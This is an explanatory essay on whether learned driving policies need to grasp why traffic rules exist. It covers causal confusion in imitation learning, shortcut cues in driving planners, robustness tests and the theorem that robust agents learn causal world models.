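# Do learned driving policies need to understand why traffic rules exist?

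## Driving policies, traffic rules and what understanding a rule could mean

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that drives a vehicle without a human driver. Cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) collect data about the street, and the part of the system called the driving policy turns that data into steering, braking and acceleration. Engineers once wrote most of the policy by hand. Now a policy learns much of its behaviour from recordings of driving or from practice in simulation, and it learns a good deal of traffic law this way without being told the rules. Whether it also needs some grasp of what the rules are for is a practical question, because signs fall down, signals lose power and police officers wave traffic through red lights.

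### The parts of a driving system

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes the classical design as a chain of modules. A mapping and localisation layer combines sensor readings with a stored map. Perception detects and classifies objects, marks out the drivable area and estimates the position and speed of nearby moving objects. Motion forecasting predicts where those road users will go over the next several seconds. A planner then chooses a path and a speed, and a controller carries them out. This design relies heavily on detailed maps, which already contain lanes that perception would otherwise have to detect.

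Engineers like modules because they can debug, improve and replace each one separately. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, find the problems between modules. A perception module may score well on detection measures that have little to do with planning, and a forecasting module may produce predictions that the planner cannot use. An end-to-end system avoids this by training the whole mapping, from sensor readings to a path or to the controls, for the final driving task. Early versions went straight from camera image to steering angle, but many current ones, as Guan and colleagues stress, keep internal structure, such as a bird's-eye representation of the scene, and train it together with the planner.

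Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, uses something in between. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes an encoder that fuses camera, lidar and radar data for fast reactions, and a vision-language model (a network trained on images and text) for rare scenes, such as a burning vehicle on a road whose lanes are physically clear. A decoder uses the output of both to produce forecasts, maps and paths for the car, and a separate validation layer checks those paths. In such a system, a traffic rule could be in several places at once (the map, the vision-language model's training text, the check on the finished path), or only in patterns that the decoder learned from data.

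### What training optimises

Policies learn most of those habits through two methods. *Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu, Fu and colleagues, 2022), an earlier study from Waymo, Google and Berkeley, gives a formula for each. Let *s* be the state of the scene, *a* an action, and π(*a* | *s*) the probability that the policy gives to that action in that state. Imitation learning in its simplest form seeks the policy that maximises the average of log π(*a* | *s*) over recorded pairs of states and expert actions. The policy scores well when it gives high probability to what the human driver did.

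That formula does not include the driver's reason for acting. If a human driver stops behind a school bus, a policy that also stops earns the same score whether its stop depends on the bus's stop arm, the flashing lamps or the brake lights of the car in front. Researchers call it causal confusion when a policy relies on something that accompanied the expert's action but did not cause it.

Reinforcement learning replaces the expert with a reward. The policy acts, usually in simulation, and training looks for the policy with the highest expected value of Σ γᵗ R(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ), where R is the reward at each step and γ is a discount on later rewards. What the policy learns therefore depends on how R is defined. Lu and colleagues added the imitation and reinforcement learning objectives together, with a weight on the imitation term, and used a simple reward. One penalty begins when the car comes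 within a metre of another vehicle and grows as the gap closes. Another begins within a metre of the road's edge and reaches its maximum a metre beyond it. There is no penalty for running a red light. The network received the state of the traffic lights as an input, but it could learn to obey them only from the imitated drivers or from the penalty for getting too close to other vehicles, when there was cross traffic.

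On the hardest scenes, the mixture cut failures by more than 38% compared with imitation alone. This is a large gain in safety, but the study counted only collisions and departures from the road as failures, so running a red light without either would have counted as a success. For its deployed system, Waymo also uses reinforcement learning in simulation and lists compliance as a training goal alongside safety and comfort, though it does not give its reward formula.

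### Cue, rule and purpose

When an American school bus stops to let children on or off, red lamps flash and a red octagonal arm bearing the word STOP swings out from its left side. The arm is meant to make drivers less likely to pass the stopped bus and hit people near it, according to the federal regulation that covers it, eCFR's *Standard No. 131; School bus pedestrian safety devices*. The California Highway Patrol reports that most school pupils who die in connection with bus travel die while getting on, getting off or near the bus.

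A policy that stops for such a bus may have any of three levels of competence. At one level, it responds to a cue, braking when it detects a red octagon beside a yellow bus.

It may represent the rule, which has conditions and exceptions that the octagon does not show. In California, under Public.Law's *Vehicle Code section 22454* (an online copy of the statute), drivers must stop when the bus has stopped to load or unload schoolchildren and displays its flashing red lamps and its arm, if it has one. They must wait until those signals cease. A driver on the other roadway of a divided or multi-lane highway does not have to stop.

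Or the policy may represent the reason for the rule, which is that children are likely to cross here and the bus may hide them. "Represent" here means that something inside the policy tracks the duty or the hazard even when the scene looks different, and that the planned path depends on it.

In ordinary traffic all three produce the same stop. They produce different behaviour when the arm does not extend, which can happen without a malfunction because the federal standard allows a switch that keeps the arm from extending while a warning sounds for the bus driver. The table gives the behaviour to expect from an idealised policy of each kind.

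| Scene | Responds only to the arm | Represents the rule | Represents the purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm out, lamps flashing, children crossing | Stops | Stops | Stops |
| Lamps flashing, arm does not extend | Drives on | Stops | Stops |
| Arm and lamps both dead, children getting off | Drives on | No special duty to stop | Stops |
| Arm out, bus on the far side of a divided highway | Stops | Drives on | Drives on unless children may cross that far |
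| Arm stuck out on an empty bus in a repair yard | Stops | Drives on | Drives on |

Even the second row is open to argument. The *California Driver's Handbook*, the official manual from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, bases the duty to stop on the flashing red lights alone, but the statute mentions lamps and arm together, so a literal reader could argue about a bus whose arm has jammed. In the third row, the purpose of the rule still calls for a stop, but the statute attaches the duty to the signals. If both are dead, only the ordinary obligation to take care around pedestrians remains. A policy that represented only the school bus rule would have no reason to treat this bus differently from a parked van, whereas one that represented what the arm is for would stop.

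Passing that test does not show that a policy represents the rule's purpose, because any policy with a strong enough penalty for hitting people will brake for a child in plain view, even if it has no concept of a school bus. A more telling test would use a stopped bus with its door open and its stop arm not working, before anyone has stepped out. Even then, a policy might have learned to treat an open bus door as one more cue. Behaviour can show that a policy does not depend on the arm alone, and it can make it more plausible that the policy represents the purpose, but it cannot rule out a longer list of cues.

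These questions have practical consequences. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith mentions recent incidents in which Waymo's robotaxis failed to stop for school buses, and the company issued a recall over the problem.

### Rules that protect and rules that coordinate

The stop arm is one of several protections against hazards that the driver may not see. The California DMV forbids drivers to pass a vehicle stopped at a crosswalk and explains that a pedestrian may be crossing out of sight. The Highway Code's *Using the road (159 to 203)*, the British equivalent, has the same rule for pedestrian crossings and also prohibits overtaking near a bend or the brow of a hill where the driver cannot see far enough ahead. On most days a driver could break these rules without meeting the hazard, which makes their purpose hard to learn from driving records. A hundred thousand miles of recordings, about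 what Lu and colleagues used, might contain thousands of cars waiting at crosswalks but no overtaking driver who hits someone, even though such accidents are the reason for the rule.

Coordination rules work differently. Keeping left is safe in Britain because everyone else does it, not because the left side of a road is inherently safer than the right. The legal scholars Richard McAdams and Janice Nadler, in *Coordinating in the Shadow of the Law* (2008), explain this with the focal point theory of compliance, which holds that when people have some shared interest in coordinating, a law that names one behaviour creates a self-fulfilling expectation that people will follow it, even without punishment or respect for the lawmaker. Their example is drivers in a new society without customs. McAdams also argues that law changes behaviour by signalling new information, as University of Chicago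 Law School's *Why Do People Obey the Law?* reports. Traffic rules seem to do both, with the protective ones mostly providing information.

"Knowing the purpose" means different things for the crosswalk rule and for keeping left. The purpose of a protective rule like the crosswalk rule is a fact about the world, roughly the probability that someone is behind the obstruction. A policy could in principle estimate that probability and act well even where there is no sign. A coordination rule like keeping left has no such fact to estimate. A policy that represented "this rule prevents head-on collisions" could not determine from that alone which side to drive on. It would also need the local convention and some estimate of whether the drivers around it are currently following it.

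Many rules both coordinate traffic and protect people. A red light keeps cars out of each other's way and also protects a pedestrian whom a turning driver has not noticed. A school bus's stop arm also coordinates, since children step into the road expecting traffic to stop. This is an argument against letting a policy set rules aside too freely in favor of their purposes. A car that stopped only when it calculated a real chance that a child was there would undermine the expectation children rely on, even if its calculations were good.

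### The law's own fallbacks

Legislators have foreseen many of the cases in which a cue fails. When a traffic light is not working, the California DMV instructs drivers to stop as if there were STOP signs in every direction, then proceed cautiously when it is safe. Under Public.Law's *Vehicle Code section 21462*, California drivers must obey a traffic signal unless a police or traffic officer directs otherwise, or unless they have to disobey it to avoid a collision or in another emergency. The California DMV says drivers must also follow firefighters' orders, "even if they conflict with existing signs, signals, or laws". During a power cut, a junction may have both a dead signal and someone directing traffic. In that case, Cal OES, California's emergency office, gives priority to the person directing traffic in *When the Power is Off, Treat Signals as Stop Signs*.

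These provisions both support and weaken the argument about purpose. They show that traffic law is more than a list of responses to signs, and that a policy which has learned only "red means stop, green means go" has learned only part of it. But a fallback is itself a rule that engineers can write down. Waymo states that its cars treat dark signals as four-way stops, although during the San Francisco blackout of December 2025 they also sent remote staff so many requests for confirmation that some cars blocked traffic while waiting. Engineers can write down exceptions too. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), a survey, describes a scheme by Manas and Paschke that adds layers of exceptions to a base rule. For example, a car must not cross a solid line except to pass a stalled vehicle, and then only with caution. A policy that seems to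 understand the purpose of a rule may often just have a more complete version of the rule.

A policy also cannot always work out from a rule's purpose what to do when a traffic light fails. In Britain, under rule 176 of The Highway Code, drivers treat a dead traffic light as an unmarked junction and proceed with great care. In California, drivers must stop. Both rules are meant to prevent collisions, but a policy that inferred the wrong country's rule from that purpose would surprise everyone else at the junction.

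### Robust to which changes?

Here, a policy is robust if it stays safe and lawful under a stated range of distribution shifts, meaning differences between the situations it was trained on and those it meets in use. The range must be specified first, because every policy stays safe and lawful under some shifts and fails under others, so "robust" means little without it.

In *TrafficSignBench*, Smirnova, Zinkovich and colleagues (2026) trained a planner on simulated drives that obeyed 34 kinds of traffic sign, then tested it on street layouts it had not seen in training. It handled the new streets fairly well, complying with the sign in 90.3% of a set of 580 test drives. Compliance fell to 28.9% when they repeated the same drives with the identity of each sign removed from the planner's input, leaving the plate in the scene as an anonymous object.

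That fall does not by itself show that the planner fails to understand the purposes of traffic rules, since even a thoughtful driver could not obey a blank one-way sign on a street with no other clue. Crosswalks were the exception. Compliance there stayed at 100% because the planner could also use the road markings and the visible pedestrians. Losing the sign may matter little where the hazard itself is in view.

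Tests of this kind are interventions, in which the experimenter sets one variable, such as the state of a signal, and leaves the rest of the scene alone. They should be closed-loop, meaning that the policy's own actions change what happens next, because comparison with a recorded path can miss a broken rule. Simulators now make such tests easy to run. Waymo (2026) describes a generative simulator for its driving system, and The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* reports that engineers can use it to adjust traffic lights, road layouts and the behaviour of other road users.

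With these tools, the question of understanding can be split into testable claims. If a policy relies on a school bus's stop arm as its cue, it should stop less often when the arm is missing but the children are still there, and it should stop needlessly when the arm is out on an empty bus. If it represents a coordination rule as an expectation that drivers share, its behaviour at a junction where the signals are out should change when other drivers stop taking turns. The hardest claim to test is that a policy needs to understand the rules. That test requires two policies that drive equally well in ordinary traffic, only one of them trained on the rules or their purposes, and a set of changes that neither has encountered. If the informed policy does no better, or if the other catches up after enough practice with failed signals and broken stop arms, then a driving policy does not need the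 purposes, at least for that set of changes.

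## Why imitation picks up the wrong cue

Causal confusion is a policy's reliance on something that merely accompanied the expert's action. Researchers had seen signs of it since at least 2006, when some driving policies performed worse when given past camera frames as well as the current one. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019), by de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, named the problem and explained how it arises.

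### The brake light on the dashboard

De Haan and colleagues imagine two identical networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. Network A is given the view through the windscreen and the dashboard, which has a lamp that comes on when the driver brakes. Network B is given the same image with the dashboard masked. Both closely reproduce the driver's actions in training, but only B drives well on the road, because A has learned to brake when the lamp is on.

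Training favours this mistake. A driver who brakes for three seconds to let a pedestrian cross produces dozens of frames, and in nearly all of them the lamp is lit and the driver is braking. The rule "brake if the lamp is on" fits almost every frame, and a lamp is easier to detect than a pedestrian. When A drives, however, the lamp comes on only after A has braked, so A has no cue to start braking.

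It is surprising that the network with less information drives better, because an extra input does little harm in most prediction tasks. In those tasks, the system meets the same kind of data in use as in training, so the correlations it learned still hold. A driving policy, however, changes its own inputs. The lamp came on in the recordings because a human driver braked, but in use it comes on only when the policy brakes.

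### Causes, nuisance variables and interventions

De Haan and colleagues make this precise with a structural causal model, a set of variables in which each is determined by an equation of the form *Yᵢ* = *fᵢ*(causes of *Yᵢ*, *Eᵢ*). Here *Eᵢ* stands for all outside influences, and a graph has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. The scene at one moment consists of factors *X*₁ to *Xₙ*. Some of them have arrows to the expert's action *A*, and the rest are nuisance variables. A nuisance variable can still correlate strongly with *A*, because both depend on the moment before. For example, braking a tenth of a second ago lit the lamp and also makes braking now very likely.

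An intervention, written do(*X* = *x*), sets *X* to *x* and cuts the arrows that lead into *X*. Switching the dashboard lamp on by hand doesn't make the human driver more likely to brake, but removing the pedestrian makes the driver much less likely to. P(brake | lamp on) is high, but P(brake | do(lamp on)) equals P(brake | do(lamp off)). Ordinary imitation fits P(brake | lamp on), while a policy that will meet changed scenes needs P(brake | do(lamp on)). De Haan and colleagues prove, under mild assumptions, that a learner which matches the expert's response to every intervention on the scene must have the right graph, meaning the right list of causes. A later theorem on robust agents is a much broader claim of this kind.

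De Haan and colleagues tested whether recordings alone can show which inputs cause an expert's actions. They used MountainCar, a toy task in which a weak car has to get up a hill. Two inputs caused the expert's action, and a third, the expert's previous action, was a nuisance variable. A standard test measures how much each input reveals about the action once the previous moment is known. The results were 0.013 and 0.019 bits for the true causes and 0.027 bits for the nuisance variable. In such a task the previous moment almost determines the present one, so each present input adds very little, and the test would rule out all three as causes. Identifying the true causes therefore requires someone to intervene in the task.

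### Searching for the right inputs

Their method first trains a single network to imitate the expert under every possible list of causes, of which there are 2ⁿ for *n* inputs. During training, the network receives the scene with a random selection of inputs blanked out, along with a record of which ones, so it learns a policy for each list. Interventions then select one of these policies in one of two ways. In the first, the policies act in the simulated task and a simple linear model estimates how much each input adds to the total reward. In the second, an expert says what to do in the situations where the policies disagree most.

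De Haan and colleagues tested imitation on MountainCar, a simulated hopping robot and three Atari games. For each task, they made a version whose input included the expert's previous action, which appeared in the Atari games as a small number in the corner of the screen. The networks and demonstrations were otherwise the same. Policies that received the previous action needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as those that didn't, or never did. In Pong, the policy that received it predicted the expert's moves on unseen recordings better than the one that didn't, but scored worse when playing the game.

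Interventions corrected much of the problem. On MountainCar and the hopping robot, the version that used reward found the true causes within tens of runs, while a rival imitation method needed about 1,500 on the robot. On two of the three Atari games, the reward version did as well as a comparable policy that had never received the number. Asking the expert worked on the two simpler tasks but not on Atari. De Haan and colleagues attribute that failure to agreement with an expert being an imperfect proxy for reward.

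The driving evidence that De Haan and colleagues cite comes from an experiment by Wang and others in the video game GTA V. A policy that received the car's past positions predicted the recordings better than one without them, but it drove little more than half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions (6.49 against 3.38 on average). The results varied widely, and nobody ran the intervention method on that task, so the experiment is consistent with causal confusion but doesn't prove it. De Haan and colleagues say they validated the method only in simpler, synthetic settings. It would also be hard to use on a real car, because it involves trying out policies that may not brake.

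### The light and the car ahead

A policy can also pick up the wrong cue when its actions don't affect its inputs. Suppose a traffic light is red or green equally often and the expert always obeys it. The policy reads the light correctly 95% of the time. The car ahead does what the light requires 98% of the time, and the two kinds of error are independent.

The probability that the reading is wrong and the car is right is 0.05 × 0.98 = 0.049, and the probability of the reverse is 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.019. When the two disagree, the car is therefore right about 2.6 times as often as the reading. The best predictor relies on the car in every disagreement, so its reading of the light never changes what it does. It errs 2% of the time, while a policy that used only the light would err 5% of the time and look worse in training.

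If the car ahead stops responding to the light, perhaps because its driver is looking at a phone, the policy that follows that car is wrong 50% of the time. A policy that used the light reading alone would still be wrong only 5% of the time.

More recordings of the same kind would not help, because the car ahead is the better predictor in those recordings. A fair number of inattentive drivers would not change the result either. If the car ahead is uninformative in a fraction *p* of encounters, the policy that follows it errs 2% + 48% × *p* of the time, which exceeds 5% only when *p* is above 6.25%, or one encounter in sixteen. Imitation training also gives all mistakes equal weight, although driving through a red light is far more dangerous than waiting at a green one.

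Real driving policies use many more cues than the traffic light and the car ahead, and a third cue that agreed with the light could lead a policy to rely on the light instead of the car. Avoiding a collision with the car ahead is also a good reason to brake. Copying that car does harm when it runs a red light or stays stopped after the light turns green.

### Repeating the last action

The strongest misleading cue is often the driver's last action, because drivers rarely change what they are doing from one tenth of a second to the next. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls a policy that just repeats this action a "copycat". According to the paper, the problem arises when the expert's actions correlate strongly over time and the policy can easily recover them from past observations. At ten frames a second, a car that waits half a minute at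 a red light produces 300 frames of waiting and then one in which the driver presses the throttle. A copycat that is already waiting gets every frame right except the last, and on the road it would wait forever. According to *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (2021), leaving past actions out of the input is not enough, because policies commonly infer them from a sequence of images.

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, measured a version of this that they call the inertia problem. Their policy, tested in the driving simulator CARLA, received one camera image, the car's speed and a navigation command such as "turn left". The policy needs the speed to judge whether to accelerate or brake. But in the recordings it learned from, a car at rest almost always stayed at rest, so the policy also learned to link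 low speed with not accelerating. Some of the trained policies stopped and never set off again. *Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2023) gives another reason why inputs such as speed cause trouble. Each added input spreads the same recordings over more combinations, so the policy more often meets a combination it has rarely trained on.

More data made the inertia problem worse. Codevilla and colleagues trained policies on 10 and on 100 hours of driving by an automated expert in one simulated town, then tested them in another town, in new weather and without traffic. With 10 hours of data, the policy completed 91% of its routes and ran out of time on 4%, while with 100 hours it completed 55% and ran out of time on 42%. This is probably because extra hours add a lot of ordinary driving and waiting but little variety.

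The same study also reports how often the policy ran red lights, which bears more directly on rules. In the training town, the share of lights it crossed on red fell from 47% with 10 hours of data to 27% with 100. In the new town and weather, the share rose from 64% to 78%, close to the 82% for an older policy trained without any examples of stopping for red lights. Even after 100 hours of lawful demonstrations, then, the larger policy stopped at hardly any of the lights in the new town. The streets were empty, so there was no car ahead to copy, and the policy may have relied on the look of familiar junctions. The success rates did not reflect any of this, because running a red light counted as a failure only if it led to a crash.

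Chance also affects which habits a network learns from demonstrations. Codevilla and colleagues compared two policies trained with the same data and settings but different random seeds. One hit other vehicles more often, and the other tended to stop when there was no hazard.

To address this, they trained the network to also predict the car's speed from the image, which pushes it to pick up visible cues that affect speed, such as free space ahead or the state of a traffic light. In the new town and weather, the success rate rose from 66% to 90% on empty streets, but only from 54% to 56% in regular traffic, and some cars still got stuck.

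Samsami, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving*, tried to select the causes explicitly. Their system compresses an overhead picture of nearby vehicles into 128 numbers and keeps only those whose past values improve a forecast of the car's speed, a test known as Granger causality. Two numbers passed, both related to nearby cars. Compared with the imitation model it builds on, the system reduced the share of test drives in which the car got stuck from 40% to 6% in the training town, and the share ending in a collision from 25% to 14%.

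The causal part of the method contributed less than those figures suggest. A variant that kept all 128 numbers failed on 22% of drives in the training town, against 20% for the full method, and on 42% against 38% in a second town. Granger causality also tests prediction without any intervention, so the car ahead in the worked example would easily count as a cause. Samsami and colleagues left the state of the traffic light out of the input. They explain that their towns were busy enough that there was usually a car in front near the lights, so including the light would have made a negligible difference. Their policy can therefore respond to the light only through what other cars do.

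### Hiding inputs, following the eyes, changing the target

The most direct remedy is to remove the misleading input, as masking does with the dashboard lamp. *Fighting Copycat Agents* uses an adversarial method during training to strip out information about the previous action. *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (2022) proposes a network whose design keeps it from learning to act on previous actions. Both methods require the engineer to know in advance which cue is wrong.

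*Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2021) presents OREO, a method that avoids that requirement. OREO groups image regions that look like the same kind of object and hides whole groups at random during training, so that the policy cannot depend on any one of them. Success rose from 18% to 30% on CARLA routes with moving obstacles, and from 43% to 70% on routes with a single turn. These are real gains, though from a low base, and training used only 150 demonstrations. OREO's developers acknowledge that it does not work out what causes what. In the worked example, hiding the car ahead some of the time would force the policy to learn to use the light. But when both are in view and point to different actions, the car is still the better predictor, and random hiding does not train the policy to favor the light.

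Where drivers look hints at which objects matter. In *GABRIL*, Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) recorded people's gaze during 71 minutes of simulated driving and added a training penalty when the network's activity was concentrated elsewhere in the image. The policy needs no eye tracker once it is trained. Its driving score beat plain imitation by 8.2% on routes from the training set and by 8.5% on the same kinds of route in new weather and lighting. The 76% figure in the abstract compares this gain with the gains of rival methods. The gain is modest and is based on one trained model per method and a sample of 40 routes. The method also assumes that drivers look only at what causes their actions. Banayeeanzade and colleagues admit that this is not always true, and they did not design the method for the copycat problem. A driver approaching a junction looks at both the light and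 the car ahead, so gaze would help a policy ignore a billboard more than it would help it choose between those two.

*Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem to the recorded human paths that the policy learns to copy. These paths contain small deviations unrelated to the scene, caused by driving style for example, and a network that fits every deviation will learn spurious cues for some of them. The paper's system therefore replaces most points of the recorded path with the centre line of the lane, trains the policy to choose a lane, and penalises planned paths that overlap with the predicted positions of other road users. On Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test in CARLA, the share of scenarios completed without a collision or infraction rose from 15% for the baseline to 48.6%. A version with no imitation penalty on the path still scored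 33.4% on the merging and overtaking scenarios, against 14.9% for pure imitation.

This is the largest improvement of the group, but it is weak evidence about causal confusion. Huang and colleagues did not alter individual inputs to see which ones their policy depended on, and better lane-keeping could account for much of the gain. Their results by type of skill are more informative. The system had the highest scores in their comparison for merging, overtaking, emergency braking and giving way, but it scored only 43.7% on traffic signs, behind five other methods, the best of which scored 56.4%. The new training signals include where lanes run and where other vehicles will be, but not what signs require.

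### Shortcuts in a recent planner

Most of these studies infer from poor driving that the policy learned the wrong cue. *PlanT 2.0* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2025) tests for this directly by changing one thing in a scene at a time. Its planner receives a list of objects with their positions and sizes instead of camera images, so such changes are easy to make and faulty perception can't explain its mistakes. The planner learned from a rule-based expert that can solve all the scenarios, and at publication it had the highest driving score of any learned planner on Bench2Drive, 92.4 out of 100.

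In one test scene, a construction site blocked the car's lane, with a traffic warning in front and cones behind it. When Gerstenecker and colleagues moved the site into the opposite lane, the planner still swerved as though its own lane were blocked. When they removed the cones but left the warning, the planner did not react to the obstacle, so its cue was the cones, and the warning had no visible effect.

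In another scene, the car had to wait for oncoming traffic before going round an obstacle. The expert pulled out only when the road was clear, so in the training data a car at an angle always had a clear road. Gerstenecker and colleagues rotated the car by hand while traffic was still coming. At around 10 to 15 degrees, the planned speed jumped to normal driving speed in all four scenarios they tried. The planner was using its own heading as a signal to go, much as network A used the dashboard lamp. Their training had already included shifted and rotated starting positions to prevent this, but these only reduced the effect.

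Leaving out an input can also make the planner rely on the wrong cue. Gerstenecker and colleagues left out the car's current speed because including it led to causal confusion and worse driving overall. Without it, the planner appears to infer the car's speed from the speed limit. In a scene with a pedestrian crossing, a higher limit moved the planned stopping point closer to the pedestrian, as if the car were going faster and needed more room to brake. A car that was moving slowly might therefore stop slowing down, or even accelerate, to match the braking pattern the planner had learned.

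PlanT 2.0's mistakes show that a policy can set a record on a standard benchmark while relying on cues that no driving instructor would accept, and that ordinary test scores will not reveal this reliance. The mistakes don't indicate what a commercial robotaxi would do at a construction site, because PlanT 2.0 is a small research model that trains in about six hours on two graphics cards, and some of them come from the narrow set of scenes in CARLA.

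### The right cue without its reason

If one of these remedies worked perfectly, the policy's action would, in de Haan and colleagues' terms, depend on exactly the variables that the expert responded to. Behind a school bus, those would be the lamps and the stop arm rather than the brake lights of the car in front. That would make the policy safer. But if the expert responded only to the signals, a policy that copied this response perfectly would still have no basis for stopping when the signals fail.

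Two of the remedies could convey some of a rule's purpose. An expert's answer about what to do when a bus has a broken arm and an open door will reflect what the arm is for, although the policy receives only the answer. De Haan and colleagues' method queries the expert only about situations that its own policies reach, so the simulation would already have to include the broken arm. Gaze data might also help, since a careful driver watches the space in front of a stopped bus before anyone steps out. Banayeeanzade and colleagues did not test for this.

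Relying only on the true cause of the expert's action can also fail. Suppose, reversing the worked example, that the car ahead still tracks the light but low sun makes the policy's reading of the light no better than chance. The policy that learned the "wrong" cue still errs 2% of the time, while the one that relies only on the true cause errs 50%. A driver who could not see the signal would watch the other cars, because their movements are evidence about it. To switch between cues in this way, a policy needs some estimate of how reliable each one is at the moment, and removing the misleading cues in training does not provide that estimate.

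## Does robustness require a causal model?

De Haan and colleagues proved that a learner must correctly identify the causes of an expert's actions to match the expert under every intervention. Richens and Everitt's proof in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) does not involve an expert. It shows that any agent that makes good decisions under a wide enough range of shifts must have learned a causal model of its environment, whatever its architecture or training. If the proof applies to driving, a policy that stays safe when signs and signals fail must contain information about the hazards that those signs and signals are there to address.

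### Two policies at a school bus

In a simplified example, a child crosses the road at 30% of the school buses that stop to unload, and in the training data the stop arm is out exactly when a child crosses. The penalty is 100 for driving past a crossing child and 1 for stopping needlessly. If *p* is the probability that a child is crossing, stopping has the lower expected penalty when 100*p* > 1 − *p*, or when *p* is above 1/101 (about 1%).

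Suppose one policy stops only when a bus's stop arm is out, while another stops whenever a child is likely to be present and treats the arm as evidence of that. Neither loses anything in training. If the arm then breaks and stays folded, and the car receives a message reporting the fault, the arm-only policy drives past every bus and loses an average of 0.3 × 100 = 30 per encounter. The other policy disregards the arm and relies on the 30% chance that a child is present, so it stops every time and loses an average of 0.7 × 1 = 0.7. No policy could do better without seeing the children, so the arm-only policy's regret (its shortfall from the best achievable result) is 30 − 0.7 = 29.3 per encounter.

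The recordings fit two causal explanations equally well, so they cannot be used to determine which policy is right. Either crossing children cause the bus driver to extend the arm, or the arm causes children to cross and nobody crosses without it. In the second case, a broken arm would mean no children, and driving on would be correct. A policy has to be right about the direction of causation to respond well to the broken arm, but recordings in which arm and child always coincide contain no information about that direction. Richens and Everitt argue that, in machine learning generally, adapting to new conditions can involve a hidden problem of causal discovery.

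### What the theorem states

The theorem concerns an agent that makes one decision *D*. The environment consists of variables such as the arm and the child, and the agent observes some of them. A known utility function *U* gives the value of each decision in each state of the environment. The true causal model is like the structural causal model of the previous section, except that it replaces each variable's equation with a probability distribution that depends on the variable's direct causes.

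A shift σ changes the environment through what Richens and Everitt call a local intervention, which replaces a variable's value *v* with some *f*(*v*), where *f* does not depend on any other variable. Examples include fixing the arm in the folded position, moving an object a metre to the left, and hiding an input from the agent. The agent also has to cope with mixtures, in which one intervention happens with probability *q* and a different one otherwise.

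Let π_σ be the agent's policy under shift σ, and π*_σ the best possible one. The agent is robust in the theorem's sense if, for every mixture of local interventions,

E[*U* | π_σ] ≥ E[*U* | π*_σ] − δ,

where δ is the largest regret allowed. Then, for almost all decision tasks that meet two further assumptions, the agent's policies determine a causal model whose probabilities *P*′ are close to the true ones:

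|*P*′(*v* | causes of *v*) − *P*(*v* | causes of *v*)| ≤ γ(δ).

The error γ(δ) is zero when δ is zero and grows in proportion to δ while δ is small. When δ is larger, the recovered graph may lack some of the weaker causal links. "Almost all" excludes only tasks with finely tuned numbers, such as one where a variable changes the spread of outcomes but never their average.

Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to work out a low-regret policy for any known shift. Under the theorem's assumptions, learning to be robust is therefore equivalent to learning the causal model.

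### Reading the model off the agent's choices

The proof gives the agent mixtures of conditions and finds the point at which its decision changes. In the school bus example, suppose the arm is always folded. With probability *q*, it is stuck in that position and nothing else has changed. Otherwise, there is certainly no child. The chance of a crossing child is now 0.3*q*. The expected loss is 30*q* for driving on and 1 − 0.3*q* for stopping. These are equal at *q* = 1/30.3, or about 0.033, so the best policy is to drive on below that value and stop above it.

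An observer who knows the penalties but not the 30% figure can infer that figure from the agent's decisions. If the decision changes at *q*, the probability of a child with a stuck arm must be 1/(101*q*), which here gives 0.3. The observer can find where the decision changes by drawing many random values of *q* and counting how often the agent drives on.

Repeating this with the arm stuck in the extended position shows the direction of causation. If crossing children cause the arm to extend, forcing it out doesn't affect whether they cross, and the decision flips at 0.033 again. If the arm causes the crossing, forcing it out guarantees that a child will cross and the decision flips at 1/101, or about 0.01, while forcing it in means the decision never flips. On a real street, causation runs partly each way, because children also step out when they expect traffic to stop. The gap between the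 two flipping points would measure how much the arm encourages them to cross.

Richens and Everitt extend this step by step to every variable that affects the utility, including ones the agent never observes. Anyone who could query the policy under all these shifts could therefore calculate a causal graph, but this does not mean that the network stores one.

How much a policy's behaviour shows about its causal knowledge depends heavily on the size of the set of shifts. If a policy is tested only with the fault message and stops, the test shows only that it behaves as if *p* were above 1%. An engineer could get the same behaviour by adding one line of code, "if the arm is reported broken, stop", and the policy would still lose only 0.7. Richens and Everitt expect that agents robust to fewer shifts yield some causal knowledge, but less than the full model.

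### From the theorem to the road

The agent in the theorem receives σ as an input, whereas a car isn't told that a stop arm is broken. This difference doesn't weaken the claim that a model is necessary. As Richens and Everitt point out, an agent that copes with unannounced shifts could also cope with announced ones by ignoring the announcement, so coping with unannounced shifts requires at least as much knowledge.

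Limited observations restrict what a causal model can achieve. Suppose the arm fails without warning in a fraction *f* of the cases in which it should extend, and the policy sees only the arm. When the arm is folded, stopping is worthwhile only if 30*f* exceeds 0.7, which means arms must fail more than about 2.3% of the time. A policy with a perfect causal model and a correct belief that arms fail 1% of the time would drive on, and would sometimes pass a child. To do better, it needs other evidence that the arm has failed, such as an open door. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) formalizes this with an agent that maintains probabilities over both which shift has occurred and the state of the world.

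One of the theorem's two further assumptions is that the agent's decision does not affect the parts of the environment that matter to it. This holds for a system that labels images but not for a car, because braking changes what the driver behind does. Ceriscioli (2026) writes in *Eliciting Causal Knowledge from Agents* that this assumption confines the result to a very limited set of tasks. In *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) drop the assumption and prove a version of the theorem for agents whose actions change their surroundings. They also show how to apply it to sequences of decisions and to several agents in one environment.

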